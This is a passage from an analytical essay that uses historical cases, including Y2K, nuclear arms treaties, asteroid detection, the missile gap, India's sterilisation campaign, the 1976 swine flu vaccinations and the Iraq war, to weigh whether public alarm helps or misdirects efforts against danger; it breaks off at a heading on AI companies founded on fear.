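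Computer specialists had discussed the year 2000 problem since the 1970s, but it reached a wide audience in 1993, when the Canadian consultant Peter de Jager published an article called "Doomsday 2000" in the trade magazine *Computerworld*. Regulators then asked banks and listed companies what they were doing about it, and in 1998 President Clinton appointed John Koskinen to coordinate the American effort. Koskinen's task was easier than a treaty negotiator's because a bank that repaired its own software kept most of the benefit, much like Dalio's household, so no bank had to wait for a rival to go first.

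Pinker puts the worldwide cost at $100 billion. The US Department of Commerce estimated about the same for the United States alone, and the consultancy Gartner expected a world total of $300 billion to $600 billion. Some of this money bought new systems that companies would have needed soon anyway, which may explain why the estimates differ so much.

The Y2K bug was real, and some programs failed early because they processed dates in 2000 before the year began. In the mid-1990s the tills at a Michigan grocer, Produce Palace, began crashing when customers used cards that expired in 2000. The owners sued the supplier and settled for $250,000. On 28 December 1999 thousands of British card machines stopped working because they checked dates four days ahead, and shopkeepers went back to paper slips. Precautions occasionally caused problems too. During a Y2K test in Los Angeles in June 1999, a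 gate at a treatment plant closed, and millions of gallons of sewage ran into a park.

These failures happened one at a time, while other companies' systems were working and technicians were free to help. They suggest a problem that was expensive and annoying rather than apocalyptic, but thousands of failures on the same morning would have been harder to repair.

### The countries that did little

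Very little went wrong with computers after midnight on 1 January 2000, but that alone can't show whether the Y2K repairs were necessary. Not everyone made repairs, however, so outcomes can be compared. Pinker writes that many countries and small businesses "had taken their chances without any Y2K preparation" and had no problems either. The Australian economist John Quiggin made a similar argument in 2005, noting that Italy and Russia had started late and spent little, yet came through about as well as Australia and the United States. He thought that for many systems it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke.

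Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who led Y2K work at the consultancy Deloitte, has long argued that disaster was avoided because people worked hard to prevent it, and that they are now mocked for succeeding. Engineers also offer reasons why Italy and Russia had few problems despite preparing less. Both countries ran much of the same commercial software as everyone else, so they received fixes that American and British customers had demanded and largely paid for. Countries that started late could also copy what others had learned, and Russia depended less on computers. If this is right, the unprepared countries were protected partly by other countries' work, much as unvaccinated children are protected in a well-vaccinated school, and their experience is weak evidence that the work was unnecessary.

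That reply works better for banks than for lifts and power stations. A fix to packaged software can reach every customer, but a Californian company that checks its own pumps doesn't repair the chips in Russian ones. Many of the most frightening predictions were about embedded chips, and they were mostly wrong. Pinker seems right about falling planes and reactor meltdowns, and right that few embedded chips both had the fault and needed to know the year.

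Payroll, billing and medical records were different. In the first months of 2000, an unfixed program at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and therefore their chances of having a baby with Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received the wrong result, and staff didn't notice until May. Quiggin's advice to wait and repair what breaks is sensible for a till that crashes, but less so for a program that keeps running and produces wrong results.

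The Y2K alarm probably led to some very useful repairs and a good deal of unnecessary checking. Nobody has an accurate breakdown of the two. A company in 1998 could not have had one either, since it had to inspect a system to learn whether it needed fixing.

### Fallout and the test ban

Two waves of public worry about nuclear weapons preceded treaties. The first began on 1 March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died that September. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against the bomb. In the United States, parents learned that strontium-90, a radioactive substance from the tests, was getting into their children's bones through milk. Scientists and volunteers in St. Louis collected hundreds of thousands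 of baby teeth to measure it.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, gives public protest much of the credit. He quotes McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, as saying that the treaty "was achieved primarily by world opinion."

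Others put more weight on the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev far more than any petition had. Both also hoped to make it harder for other countries, above all China and West Germany, to get the bomb. The negotiators also had a technical reason to choose this kind of ban. A ban on all tests would have required inspections on Soviet territory to distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes, and the two sides couldn't agree on the number of inspections. Both sides could detect atmospheric tests from a distance.

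These explanations are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. The missile crisis made leaders fear war, which may explain why they wanted a treaty in 1963, but not why they signed one that did little to prevent war. The fear of fallout explains why the treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Without the protests, Kennedy and Khrushchev might well have settled on a different kind of agreement, like the one that June to set up a direct communications link.

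The treaty succeeded in reducing fallout. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the open air for years, but contamination fell sharply after the two biggest testers stopped doing so. The treaty did much less to prevent nuclear war. The governments that signed moved their tests underground, and the United States went on to carry out several hundred more tests than it had before 1963. Underground testing let the weapons laboratories continue their work without the fallout that people feared, and the movement shrank once milk was less contaminated. People's worry led to action that did more good than harm, but that action was aimed at fallout, which was a smaller danger than nuclear war.

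### The freeze and *The Day After*

The second wave came in the early 1980s, when surveys found a sharp rise in worry about nuclear war. In 1980 the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. In November 1982 voters supported a freeze in eight of the nine states that voted on one, and the following May the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour. In Western Europe millions of people demonstrated against NATO's plan to deploy new American missiles there in response to the Soviet SS-20.

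On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear war destroys Kansas City and slowly kills the people of nearby Lawrence. Researchers knew the broadcast date in advance, so they could question people before and after the film. William Adams and his colleagues at George Washington University interviewed people across the country by telephone and found almost no change in their views of defence policy or President Reagan. The psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak found that the film did more to make viewers think about nuclear war and say they would work to prevent one than to change their views about weapons.

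Supporters of the freeze had hoped for a larger effect, and the White House had feared one. The effect may have been small because most Americans already supported a freeze, so the film had few people left to convert. The government's prepared reply, which Secretary of State George Shultz gave on television straight afterwards, may also have limited the effect. The studies count against Pinker's fear of paralysis, at least in the short run. There is little sign that viewers gave up, even though the film offered them no hope or remedy and ended with a note that a real war would probably be worse.

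The film's most important viewer was Reagan, who saw it at Camp David in October, before the public did, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed." He concluded that the country must do everything it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. Supporters of the new missiles would have agreed with both aims, and supporters of the freeze would have agreed with the aim of preventing nuclear war. The missiles began arriving in Europe the next month.

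Four years later, in December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all of the two countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under inspection, including the ones the Europeans had marched against.

### Who deserves the credit for the INF Treaty?

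Scholars still disagree about why Reagan moved towards negotiation. Wittner argues that protest pushed him there and that Gorbachev had absorbed the movement's ideas, in part through Soviet scientists who knew Western campaigners. The political scientist Beth Fischer thinks that Reagan changed course between the autumn of 1983 and January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power. She points to the film The Day After, a briefing on American war plans and a NATO exercise that alarmed the Soviet leadership. In her account, worry still contributed to the change, but it was mainly Reagan's own worry.

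Reagan's admirers say nearly the opposite, that the treaty became possible because NATO ignored the protesters. In their view, a freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet missiles in place and given the West nothing to trade for them. Other historians give most of the credit to Gorbachev, who had a failing economy and wanted to spend less on weapons.

The history of the American negotiating position suggests that both the protesters and their opponents contributed. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. This "zero option" was partly a response to the demonstrations in Europe, although the protesters had not asked for it and most of them distrusted Reagan. Some of the officials who favoured it expected Moscow to refuse, as it did until Gorbachev accepted. The protests gave Reagan more reason to make the offer, and the deployment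 of the American missiles gave Gorbachev more reason to accept it.

It is much harder to say what would have happened without a movement than in the case of CFCs. Gorbachev and Reagan might have reached a similar treaty on their own, or they might have settled for limiting the number of missiles, as arms negotiators usually had before.

The treaty covered only about 4% of the two countries' warheads, and it lapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of cheating. By then few people were marching against nuclear weapons.

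### Looking for asteroids

Asteroids never caused a comparable fright. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an impact had wiped out the dinosaurs. Astronomers began asking for money to look for other large objects, but had some trouble getting politicians to take them seriously. In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some about as wide as the Earth. That same week a committee of the House of Representatives voted to ask NASA for a plan to find the asteroids and comets that might threaten the Earth.

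In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, the size that could cause a global disaster. It reached the target around 2010, and for most of that time it spent only about $4 million a year. Asteroids of this size hit the Earth roughly once in 500,000 years, or about a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. Astronomers have now found about 95% of them, and none is on course to hit us in the next hundred years. The remaining risk comes from the 5% not yet found, so the chance of an impact in the coming century is about 1 in 100,000 (5% × 1/5,000).

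The Earth was as safe in 1994 as it was after the asteroid search, but nobody knew it at the time. The case is unusual because the first precaution against the danger was also the way to find out whether the danger existed. If astronomers had found a large asteroid heading for Earth, they would probably have had decades to deal with it.

On 26 September 2022, NASA tested a way to deflect an asteroid. Its DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that circles a larger one and posed no threat. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 32 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success. Deflecting an asteroid headed for Earth would require years of warning, because the effect of a small push has to build up over a long distance.

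Deflection technology could also do harm. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can push one towards it. Since harmless near misses are much more common than real threats, they argued that building the technology too early might raise the risk. Crashing one spacecraft into Dimorphos falls far short of the ability they feared.

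### A 3% chance of impact

The system faced a real alarm after 27 December 2024, when a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide that might hit the Earth in December 2032. An object of that size could devastate a city. The estimated chance of impact passed 1% in January, which triggered a formal notice from the International Asteroid Warning Network. It reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest ever recorded for an asteroid of that size or larger, and fell almost to zero within a week.

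The estimated chance of impact changed as it should have, though to a newspaper reader this may have looked like a scare that the experts built up and then withdrew. Early observations showed only that the asteroid would cross the Earth's path somewhere along a very long line. If that line is 1.27 million kilometres long and every point on it is equally likely, the Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, covers 1% of it. If better observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the Earth covers 3.1%. The chance keeps rising as the line shortens, until the Earth is no longer on the line and the chance collapses.

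Astronomers published each new estimate of the impact probability and explained that it would probably rise before it fell. They booked time on the James Webb Space Telescope to continue observing the asteroid. Space agencies met to discuss what a deflection might involve, but they didn't need to choose a method yet because the possible impact was almost eight years away.

Surveys suggest that people support this work without being frightened. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans said watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, while 12% said the same of sending astronauts to the Moon. Presumably few of them were very worried about an impact. A small group of specialists did the worrying, and everyone else let them do the work. This counts against a strong version of Dalio's principle, in which people who don't worry will leave themselves exposed.

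Even in the search for asteroids, progress has depended partly on frights. Spending on the search grew tenfold in the years around 2013, when a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. Approval without alarm was enough to keep a cheap programme going, but not to fund an expensive one. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the asteroids over 140 metres by 2020, but did not provide enough money, so fewer than half are known.

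### Why these cases are the ones people remember

These four successes don't show that alarm usually works. Suppose there were 200 serious dangers, half of which set off public alarm, and people dealt with 30 in each half. Alarm would have made no difference, but a historian looking for alarms that were followed by prevention would still find 30. To learn whether alarm helps, she would also need to count the 70 alarms that led nowhere and the 30 dangers that people dealt with quietly. Quiet prevention, such as an engineer strengthening a bridge before anyone complains, is especially hard to find because it doesn't make the news.

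The four cases also had favourable conditions. A couple of dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, two leaders could abolish a class of missiles, and one American agency can search the sky for asteroids on everybody's behalf. Y2K involved millions of decision-makers, but each could protect itself. There was usually a known remedy too, such as using butane instead of CFCs in spray cans, storing years as four digits instead of two, or testing nuclear weapons underground.

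Climate change shows what happens when these conditions are missing. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously in March 1988. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions, which President George W. Bush rejected as harmful to the economy, citing a Senate vote of 95 to 0. Sunstein explains elsewhere that the ozone treaty owed a great deal to pressure from the American government and from American companies that were leading the search for substitutes. No company like DuPont was ready to sell a replacement for fossil fuels, and the United States expected to pay heavily for benefits that would go mostly to other countries. Yet Americans were hardly less worried about the climate in 1997 than they had been about ozone ten years earlier, when ozone ranked below tap water among their concerns.

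The success rate of past alarms also tends to overstate the chances of preventing present dangers. Dangers that have a cheap remedy and few people to persuade tend to get fixed, and those that remain do so partly because they are harder to fix.

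## Historical cases in which alarm misdirected effort

Alarm has also led people to spend heavily on dangers that were smaller than they thought, and sometimes to choose remedies that killed people. Pinker gives the missile gap and the invasion of Iraq as examples. Worried people also acted in the race to build an atomic bomb before Germany, India's sterilisation campaign and the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976. These cases raise similar doubts about Dalio's principle. But critics of alarm remember such cases because they went badly, just as its defenders remember the ozone layer, so they don't show how often alarm misleads people.

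### A shock, an apple and a buried canal

People who are frightened enough of an outcome tend to think about how bad it would be and overlook how likely it is. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) illustrates this with an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee that asked people how much they would pay to avoid an imaginary study in which they might either lose $20 or get a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The table gives the median answers.

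| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People said they would pay $10 to avoid a near-certain shock and $7 to avoid a 1% chance of one. If they had weighed the shock by its probability, the second figure would have been about 10 cents, or somewhat more if they disliked taking risks. However, the shocks were hypothetical, and different people answered each question.

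Sunstein got a weaker result when he asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. Making the risk ten times larger raised the average offer by 173% when he described the cancer plainly, and by only 81% when he described it in gruesome detail. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

Neglecting probability can also make people complacent. In another study that Sunstein cites, researchers told people that their chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 50,000 trips, roughly a lifetime of driving, the risk adds up to about 1 in 80. Sunstein also accepts that when people can't assign a probability at all, concentrating on the worst case may be sensible. Someone who fears an unprecedented catastrophe isn't necessarily neglecting probability,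 because the probability may be unknown.

An availability cascade, unlike probability neglect, requires a group of people. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) uses the term for a chain reaction in which a claim becomes more believable as more people repeat it. For example, a mother who knows nothing about pesticides hears her neighbours worrying about one and reasonably assumes that they know something. A local politician has doubts but keeps quiet because he doesn't want to seem careless about children's health. The next person hears a lot of worry and no objections, so she finds the danger even easier to believe.

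One example is the 1989 alarm over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer. The Natural Resources Defense Council estimated that Alar would give cancer to about one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to it, and planned its campaign so that people would hear the message repeatedly from different outlets. The television programme *60 Minutes* reported the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. Many schools stopped serving apples, and one caller asked whether it was safer to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months.

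The EPA put the risk from Alar at 1 in 111,000, and later at 1 in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the campaigners' figure. The manufacturer still withdrew it from the American market that year. Kuran and Sunstein treat the episode as a costly mistake, but they cite two scientists who thought the case against Alar was sound. Even a risk of 1 in 250,000 might be worth removing if growers had a safe substitute.

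Their main example, Love Canal, is less clear still. This neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, was next to a buried chemical dump. Protests by residents from 1978 led governments to move hundreds of families and helped bring about a law on cleaning up waste sites. Congress had authorised $13.6 billion for this by 1994. Kuran and Sunstein wrote that nobody had proved the dump to be a significant risk to anyone. But *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents* (Austin and colleagues, 2011) later traced births to 980 women who had lived there, and found more premature births than expected among children born before the families moved away. This makes Love Canal a poor example of a false alarm, although it doesn't prove that the chemicals were responsible.

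Cascades can also spread true warnings. Kuran and Sunstein say that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to long-ignored problems. Most of the Americans who gave up aerosols in the 1970s had not studied atmospheric chemistry, but the warning they acted on was correct.

### The missiles that nobody could find

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use by some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to a 1968 paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Newspapers and politicians began to speak of a "missile gap" that would leave the United States open to attack.

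By February 1960 the agencies had lowered their forecasts, but not nearly enough. Parkinson and Potter, in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a declassified CIA history, compare the number of Soviet launchers that the agencies expected with the number that existed:

| | Actual number | Agencies' forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
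| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The analysts had some reason to expect a large force. They could detect test flights, so they knew the missile worked, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1959 that his factories were mass-producing it. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. The analysts therefore decided, in the words of the CIA paper, that a lack of firm evidence "could not be interpreted to mean absence of deployment."

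But the agencies also had evidence that the force was small. In November 1958 a panel of missile experts expected 20 to 30 more test flights by the following July, but only 15 had taken place by late August. Roland Inlow, who headed a CIA branch that studied missiles, calculated that a force of about 500 would require many factories and perhaps 500,000 construction workers. That many people would be hard to hide, and nobody had found any sign of them. If the agencies had treated this as evidence, they might have cut their forecasts a year or two earlier.

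The armed services also had reasons to prefer particular forecasts. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the estimate of August 1960 and say they served each service's short-term interests. The Air Force, which wanted more American bombers and missiles, argued for a forecast of 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The Army and the Navy, which competed with it for money, thought 200 more likely.

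That same month an American satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, told them that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September 1961 the agencies issued a new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They now thought the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 ICBM launchers, because it had decided to build few of its cumbersome first model and wait for a better one. The Air Force still believed there were about 50. The agencies forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, which proved correct.

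The Soviet threat was real, but Americans had worried about the wrong missiles. The same estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of Western Europe.

### Did the missile gap start the arms race?

The nuclear arms race had started before the fear of a missile gap that Pinker says "set off" the race of the 1960s. The United States made its first ICBM a top priority in 1955 and began work on submarine-launched missiles the next year. Its stockpile of warheads more than doubled between 1955 and 1957.

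Fear of a missile gap did add to the pressure for more missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and early in his presidency he asked Congress to pay for more missiles and build them faster. But the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles and hundreds of submarine-launched missiles even after satellites showed that the gap did not exist, which suggests that the gap was not his main reason. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the political scientist Desmond Ball traced the size of this force largely to bargaining between the White House, Congress and an Air Force that wanted many more missiles.

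Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave another explanation in 1967, saying that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about what the Soviet Union planned to build. Photographs could show how many missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961 but not how many it would have in 1966, so American officials could stop believing in the missile gap and still fear a future one.

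By building missiles to close a supposed gap, the United States helped to create the Soviet force it feared. Many historians think that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the American lead, and after he had to remove them, his successors built more than 1,000 ICBMs. This looks like what Robert Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy, although American analysts in 1961 believed that Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred ICBMs. Fear of a missile gap probably made the arms race somewhat faster and larger, but didn't start it.

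Worry also helped to correct the error. President Eisenhower approved the satellite programme in early 1958, soon after Sputnik, and kept funding it through a dozen failures. Unlike building missiles, this precaution could reveal whether the danger existed, as the search for asteroids can.

### The race against Germany

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible. It pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The fear was reasonable, since Germany had some of the world's best physicists and was about to start a war.

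By the middle of 1942 German officials had decided not to attempt an atomic bomb on an industrial scale, just as the United States was beginning to do so. British intelligence officers concluded by early 1944 that Germany was doing no large-scale work on a bomb, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, was unwilling to rely on their conclusion. Stronger evidence came that November, when the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who had followed the Allied armies into Strasbourg, read papers that German scientists had left behind. By his account, he told an American officer it was wonderful that the United States would not have to use its own bomb, and the officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

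Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined the Manhattan Project only because he feared a German bomb. Once he learned that Germany had given up its bomb program, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain in December 1944. Almost none of his colleagues left with him. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that many of them wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared that leaving would hurt their careers. He also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, the project's director, say in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union.

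Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first atomic test. In August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of the year. Historians still dispute whether the bombings shortened the war and so saved lives, but they had nothing to do with the danger that had started the project, which was that Germany might build a bomb first.

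After American floods, homeowners let their insurance lapse while they were still at risk. At Los Alamos, by contrast, work on the atomic bomb began as a precaution against a German one and continued after that threat had passed. It continued because more than 100,000 people were by then working on the project and its leaders had found new uses for the bomb. Better intelligence alone would not have stopped it. Roosevelt would have had to decide in 1942, before so many people had a stake in finishing the bomb, what he would do if Germany turned out not to have one.

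The project also alarmed other countries. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed why and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a bomb. Secrecy meant to keep information from Germany thus gave the Soviet Union an important clue. Competition among AI companies may carry a similar risk that rivals will see one group's precautions as a sign that it is ahead.

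### *The Population Bomb* and India's sterilisation quotas

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the American biologist Paul Ehrlich declared that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over." He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, regardless of any emergency programmes. Famines did kill many people in that decade, notably in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, but far fewer than he predicted.

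Anyone who took the forecast literally might have given up, as Pinker fears, but Ehrlich wanted drastic action. An Indian minister had suggested sterilising every man with three or more children, and Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have pressed India to do it and should have offered helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments.

Western governments were already putting pressure on India. During the droughts of the mid-1960s, President Johnson released American grain in small instalments, partly to make India do more to improve its farming and lower its birth rate. The World Bank and other foreign donors later paid for family planning there.

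In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, took up sterilisation as a personal cause. State governments competed to exceed their quotas and passed them down to teachers, police officers and clerks, who could lose pay if they failed to bring in enough people. Some poor families could not get housing or food rations unless a family member had the operation. In November 1976 police surrounded the village of Uttawar, near Delhi, and took away hundreds of men. Doctors then sterilised many of them.

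Doctors in India sterilised about 2.7 million people in the year from April 1975 and 8.3 million in the following year. Nobody knows how many of these 11 million consented freely. An official inquiry later linked 1,774 deaths to the operations.

India had adopted a national family planning policy in 1952, and many of its own officials and politicians feared overpopulation long before Ehrlich's book appeared, so it would be too simple to blame him. Foreign pressure had been at least as strong ten years earlier, so it cannot explain why the worst coercion began in 1976. The emergency explains the timing much better, because it silenced the newspapers, courts and opposition parties that might have stopped the campaign. The foreign alarm mattered mainly because it made coercion seem respectable. McNamara, by then at the World Bank, visited India in November 1976 and praised its government for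 tackling population growth.

Gandhi finally held an election in March 1977 and lost, in part because of the sterilisations. The number of operations fell below a million the next year, and public distrust hurt voluntary family planning too, so the campaign failed even by the standards of those who feared overpopulation. Birth rates had begun to fall before the campaign and kept falling afterwards without compulsion. Indian women now have about two children on average.

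New varieties of wheat did far more to prevent famine. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Norman Borlaug, the American plant scientist who developed much of this wheat, was very worried about population growth and warned about it in his 1970 Nobel lecture. Sanjay Gandhi worried about the same danger, but he responded by setting sterilization quotas.

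### Forty million injections

In February 1976 a young soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus normally found in pigs. Scientists thought it was related to the virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918. Up to 230 soldiers at the base had caught it, but investigators found no outbreak anywhere else.

David Sencer, the head of the federal disease control agency, recommended vaccinating the whole country against swine flu before winter. The health secretary, David Mathews, passed on a projection that the virus would kill a million Americans. According to *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, the experts' private estimates of the chance of an epidemic ranged from about 2% to 20%, but the advice that reached President Ford included no such figures. On 24 March 1976, Ford announced that the government would offer the vaccine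 to everyone.

Even a 2% chance of a million deaths implies an expected loss of 20,000 lives, so it made sense to produce a vaccine. It was less clear that people should get it before the virus reappeared. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, came to favour storing it and waiting. But flu spreads fast and a vaccine takes about two weeks to protect anyone, so waiting would have led to more deaths if the epidemic had come.

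Congress, meanwhile, was reluctant to pass a law protecting the manufacturers from lawsuits. Then an unknown illness killed 29 people after a convention of military veterans in Philadelphia. Tests quickly ruled out swine flu (the cause was a bacterium, now called *Legionella*), but the scare had people thinking about epidemics, and Congress passed the law within days.

By the time the injections began on 1 October, the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak. More than 40 million Americans received the vaccine over the next ten weeks. Some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, and the epidemic never came. Later studies estimated that the vaccine caused about one additional case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than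 400 cases. About 30 of the vaccinated people who developed the syndrome died.

The officials treated making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision, and they did not settle in advance what would make them stop. If they had agreed to review the programme in September, the quiet winter in the Southern Hemisphere would have been a good reason to store the vaccine. Sencer still defended his choice thirty years later. He and his former colleague Donald Millar argued that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to do too little.

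### Iraq and the mushroom cloud

In an October 2002 speech, President George W. Bush said that the United States could not wait for final proof of Iraq's weapons, because the proof might be "a mushroom cloud". Vice President Dick Cheney had argued similarly a year earlier, according to *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), by the journalist Ron Suskind. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain.

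This policy seems to be based on probability neglect. A 1% chance of a nuclear attack can be worth acting on, but only after weighing the response's downsides and its chance of failing.

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the nuclear claim. The CIA told Congress that Saddam Hussein seemed unlikely to attack the United States with such weapons unless he thought an American invasion was coming. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the nuclear inspections, Mohamed ElBaradei, said inspectors had found no evidence of a revived programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Investigators eventually concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles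 of chemical or biological weapons. Iraq Body Count, which compiles reports of deaths, has recorded about 200,000 violent civilian deaths since the invasion.

Pinker says that the possibility of Iraqi nuclear weapons "justified" the invasion, which leaves open whether anybody invaded because of it. There is good evidence that some officials wanted war for other reasons. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998. Minutes of a British government meeting in July 2002 record a report from Washington that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy." Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said in 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the one reason for war that everyone could agree on.

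But the Bush administration had not invaded Iraq before the attacks of September 2001. In *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), which draws on interviews with many of the officials, the historian Melvyn Leffler argues that they were truly afraid of another attack, as well as overconfident about American power. Commanders gave the invading troops chemical protection suits, which suggests that they expected the troops to need them. Fear probably made Bush less willing to tolerate Saddam, and it certainly helped him win public support. Still, his officials chose which fears to talk about, and some had already settled on removing Saddam before the attacks.

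The obvious way to catch the error was to give the inspectors more time. They could have kept checking the sites that American intelligence considered most suspicious, where they were already finding nothing, although they could never have proved that Iraq had no hidden weapons. Saddam had let them in largely because American troops were gathering on his border, so the alarm had been useful before the war began.

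### Were the warnings unreasonable?

A warning may prove false and still have been right to give. Einstein could not have known in 1939 that Germany would abandon the bomb, and Sencer could not have known in March 1976 that the virus would disappear. As with the family leaving Washington during a nuclear crisis, it is fairer to judge them by what they knew at the time. This defense weakens as evidence arrives. It applies much better to the missile estimate of December 1957 than to that of August 1960, and it hardly applies to the decision to invade Iraq while inspectors were still at work.

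Ignoring a true warning can also be far worse than believing a false one. In October 1985 Colombian geologists published a map that showed the town of Armero in the path of mudflows from the volcano Nevado del Ruiz. Some politicians and journalists called it alarmist. The volcano erupted five weeks later, and the mud killed more than 20,000 people, many of whom could have walked to higher ground in the two hours before it arrived. Preventing one disaster like Armero would justify a great many mistakes like the swine flu vaccinations, but not many like the war in Iraq. The vivid examples that lead people to overreact may also be the best cure for such neglect. Sunstein points out in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that people are much more likely to protect themselves when somebody reminds them of past disasters.

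Defenders of alarm can also blame the harm on the remedies governments chose, not on the alarm itself. Governments usually had a milder option, such as satellites, better wheat, a stored vaccine or more inspections. These would have been worth having even if the alarm was false, and people could have stopped using them without much loss, whereas nobody can reverse an invasion or most sterilisations.

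Worry is still partly to blame, because frightened people choose the remedy. If fear makes them think less about probabilities, as the electric shock experiment suggests, it may make an extreme measure look more reasonable than it is. Fear can also silence doubters. Few politicians in 1989 wanted to defend a chemical on children's apples, and few in 2002 wanted to seem relaxed about a nuclear attack.

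Kuran and Sunstein propose to protect regulators from sudden public demands through more scientific review, more cost-benefit analysis, and a public database of risks. These measures might have helped with Alar, where government scientists were calmer than the public and probably closer to the truth. They would have done little about the missile gap or Iraq, where government experts were wrong and the public could not see the evidence. In India, officials were already well protected from public pressure, and an election finally stopped them.

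## What warnings about AI have led to so far

Alarm about AI may have led to the race to build it. People who feared AI founded two of the companies that now compete hardest to make it more powerful.

### Companies founded on fear

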